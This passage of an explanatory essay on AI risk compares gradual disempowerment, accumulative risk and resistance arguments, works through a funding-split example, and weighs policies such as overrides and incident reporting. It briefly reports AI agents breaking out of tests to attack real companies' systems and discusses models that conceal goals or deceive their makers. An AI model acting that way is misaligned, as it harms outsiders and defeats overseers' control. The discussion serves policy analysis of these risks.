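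Both sides of the dispute have to adjust their arguments. Researchers who doubt that AI would defy its makers outside a contrived experiment now have cases in which it attacked real companies' systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect testing to expose bad behaviour before anyone relies on a system. In these cases it did, but the tests harmed outsiders. AlgorithmWatch's argument that extinction is a comfortable subject for AI companies looks weaker once misbehaving agents can lead to lawsuits. On 4 December 2026, Reuters reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue, however, that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

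### Gradual disempowerment, premise by premise

The breakouts are a small version of the sudden form of losing control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, examine the slow form, and for them lost jobs and automated decisions are part of how it happens. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly serve people's interests, but nothing guarantees that they will.
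2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying for laws that help it replace more.
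6. If all of them drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps permanently.

No AI has to rebel at any point. Each system could do exactly what its owner asked.

Taxes illustrate the second and third premises. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages. If it treats people so badly that they do a tenth less work, it loses about $8 billion. Now suppose AI does most of the work, and only $10 billion comes from taxes on wages and the rest from taxes on AI companies' profits. The same drop in work would cost the government about $1 billion. The government could still choose to treat people well, but it would have less reason to.

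Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Such governments can often ignore the public while paying the army and the elite to stay loyal.

The comparison also shows that the third premise is the weakest, because people who lose economic importance don't automatically lose political influence. Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. It was already a democracy when the oil money arrived, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the conditions that helped to create them. Pensioners are another counterexample, since they do little paid work but governments court them because they vote. Their influence may help to explain why the Australian Senate voted to restore the override in home-care assessments.

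Neither example settles the question, because Norway still needs Norwegians to run its offices, police and army, and pensioners have children who work. Kulveit and colleagues emphasize this dependence on people. A vote has force partly because officials carry out the result, and a ruler who wanted to ignore it would need help from soldiers and police. People in all these jobs can refuse orders. They are far from a perfect safeguard, as the two officials who misled others about Robodebt showed, but a government could ignore an election much more easily if software that always obeyed replaced them.

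The premise is therefore plausible for a society that has automated its administration and security forces as well as its economy, but much less convincing for one in which many people have merely lost their jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why, if AI takes most jobs, taxing its owners and paying everyone an income might not be enough. That would keep people fed, but they would depend on the state for money when it no longer needed their taxes. They could end up comfortable in a growing economy but with little say over its direction. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

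### Accumulating risk

Kasirzadeh also connects present harms with catastrophe, but through collapse instead of drift. On the usual "decisive" account, an extremely capable AI abruptly causes a disaster. On the "accumulative" account, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse it can't recover from. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that existing kinds of AI could raise the risk from other sources.

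Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and faked videos have left people unsure what to believe. Automated traders make markets less stable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust each other can't organise a response. Some regional conflicts turn into larger wars. None of the earlier harms would have destroyed civilisation on its own.

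One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic to show how quickly a local crisis can become global. But the pandemic is also evidence of resilience, since economies and supply chains recovered, and vaccines spread through the same connections as the virus. A critic could also object that the theory is too complex to predict anything. Kasirzadeh treats the complexity as an advantage because it reflects how societies work, but accepts that the idea needs simulations and empirical monitoring. The theory will be hard to confirm or refute until somebody can say which measurements would show that society was approaching a threshold.

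Narayanan and Kapoor share Kasirzadeh's interest in slow social damage but disagree with her about where it leads. They note that her 2040 scenario still relies heavily on attackers, whereas they worry about ordinary businesses and governments pursuing their interests. They think the resulting harms will be extremely serious but probably not existential.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both theories for leaving out resistance. They describe only feedback that makes things worse, in which companies use their power to gain more, or distrust leads to surveillance and then to more distrust. Historically, people have also pushed back by striking, organising, passing laws and refusing to use things. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause a social upheaval before such AI arrives. That upheaval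 could slow the process, redirect it or turn it violent.

The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that each attempt has a drawback. A country that limits AI may fall behind its rivals, and a government that protects culture from AI gains power over what people read. But Jedlička is right that they explain why each form of resistance might fail without explaining when it would succeed.

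The cases in earlier sections show that resistance often works but tends to be slow. Robodebt's victims won compensation after about six years, and two US states have changed their laws on pricing software. But the Robodebt formula did not become more capable while its victims organised. Gradual disempowerment is most dangerous if AI changes society faster than people can organise, or if it weakens the courts, unions and newspapers they would use to resist.

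Present harms and loss of control may be connected, but the same work may not reduce both. Better rules for hiring software, for example, might do nothing to stop an AI system from deceiving its makers. Kasirzadeh accepts this and recommends different institutions for each danger: central, international oversight of the most advanced systems, and a network of sector regulators that share their findings. Someone would still have to decide how much to spend on each.

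### Dividing a budget

Suppose a foundation has $5 million to divide between research on loss of control and audits of automated decisions. It estimates the average expected harm at 1,000 units from loss of control and 200 from bad automated decisions. The table shows how much harm the foundation thinks each additional million would prevent.

| | 1st million | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
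| Research on loss of control | 30 | 18 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Audits of automated decisions | 24 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Spending all $5 million on loss of control would prevent 30 + 18 + 9 + 5 + 3 = 65 units. If the foundation instead spends each million where it prevents the most, it prevents 30 + 24 + 18 + 14 + 10 = 96 units. That puts $2 million into loss of control and $3 million into audits, even though loss of control is five times as large a risk. If another funder had already paid for the first $2 million of audits, the best split would be $3 million for loss of control and $2 million for further audits.

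People who disagree about the risks may disagree less about the budget than they expect. Halving every figure in the first row would leave the best split unchanged, and doubling them would move only one million. But multiplying them by ten would shift all the money to loss of control, and dividing them by ten would shift all of it to audits. Real estimates differ by at least that much, so the method can't settle the dispute. Anyone who thinks that a violation of rights can't be traded against other harms would reject the whole table.

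New evidence could still narrow the disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments. On both extinction and jobs, the guests disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both consider extinction unacceptable, but they differ over how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. The opposing arguments contradicted each other in 37% of the pairs on jobs, compared with 82% on extinction. However, podcast guests aren't a fair sample of the dispute, and more data won't resolve the part of AlgorithmWatch's objection to the arithmetic that is about values.

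### Measures that conflict and measures that serve both aims

Some policies reduce one danger but increase the other. If only a few companies may build or release powerful AI, governments can watch them more easily, which would help against loss of control, but customers would depend even more on those companies. Publishing a model's weights protects customers from losing access to it, but nobody can recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous.

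Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, by which they mean making society better able to withstand harm wherever it starts. In May 2026 they warned against "extraordinary" interventions, which restrict something before it has caused harm, burden companies that aren't directly responsible for the misuse, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. The order that made Anthropic withdraw two models the following month did all three. They also argue that such restrictions gain only a few months, because other developers catch up quickly. Defenders could use those months to fix their systems, so the argument is stronger against permanent restrictions than against short delays.

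Other measures, such as the power to override a system, help whichever camp is right. An assessor raising a care budget that is too low and an engineer stopping an AI agent both need the authority to step in, enough information to know when, and enough time. Stix and colleagues add the precaution of giving a system only the access it needs for its task, which makes overrides less urgent. Limiting how far software may change a rent without approval follows the same principle as limiting which computers an agent may reach. Overrides are less reliable against a system that hides what it is doing, so they can't replace research on deception.

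Incident reporting also serves both aims. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the existing AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it records only what journalists find and consider interesting. A compulsory system could cover both an agent that leaves its test environment and software that wrongly stops a benefit payment. If the Australian government had published how many Robodebt demands it withdrew each month and why, outsiders might have recognised the fault in the formula in the first year. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help expose what organisations leave out of their reports.

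Outside auditors need access that the organisations they examine would often prefer not to give. METR was able to examine how OpenAI's agents had behaved, and Australia's Ombudsman was able to examine how the government had introduced its care algorithm, but Workday has so far kept its bias tests from the people suing it. Audits for loss of control also need different skills from audits for economic and social harms. A person who can tell whether a model is concealing its goals may know nothing about motor neurone disease. One law could give both kinds of auditor the right to see records and publish findings, but each kind of audit would still need its own funding.
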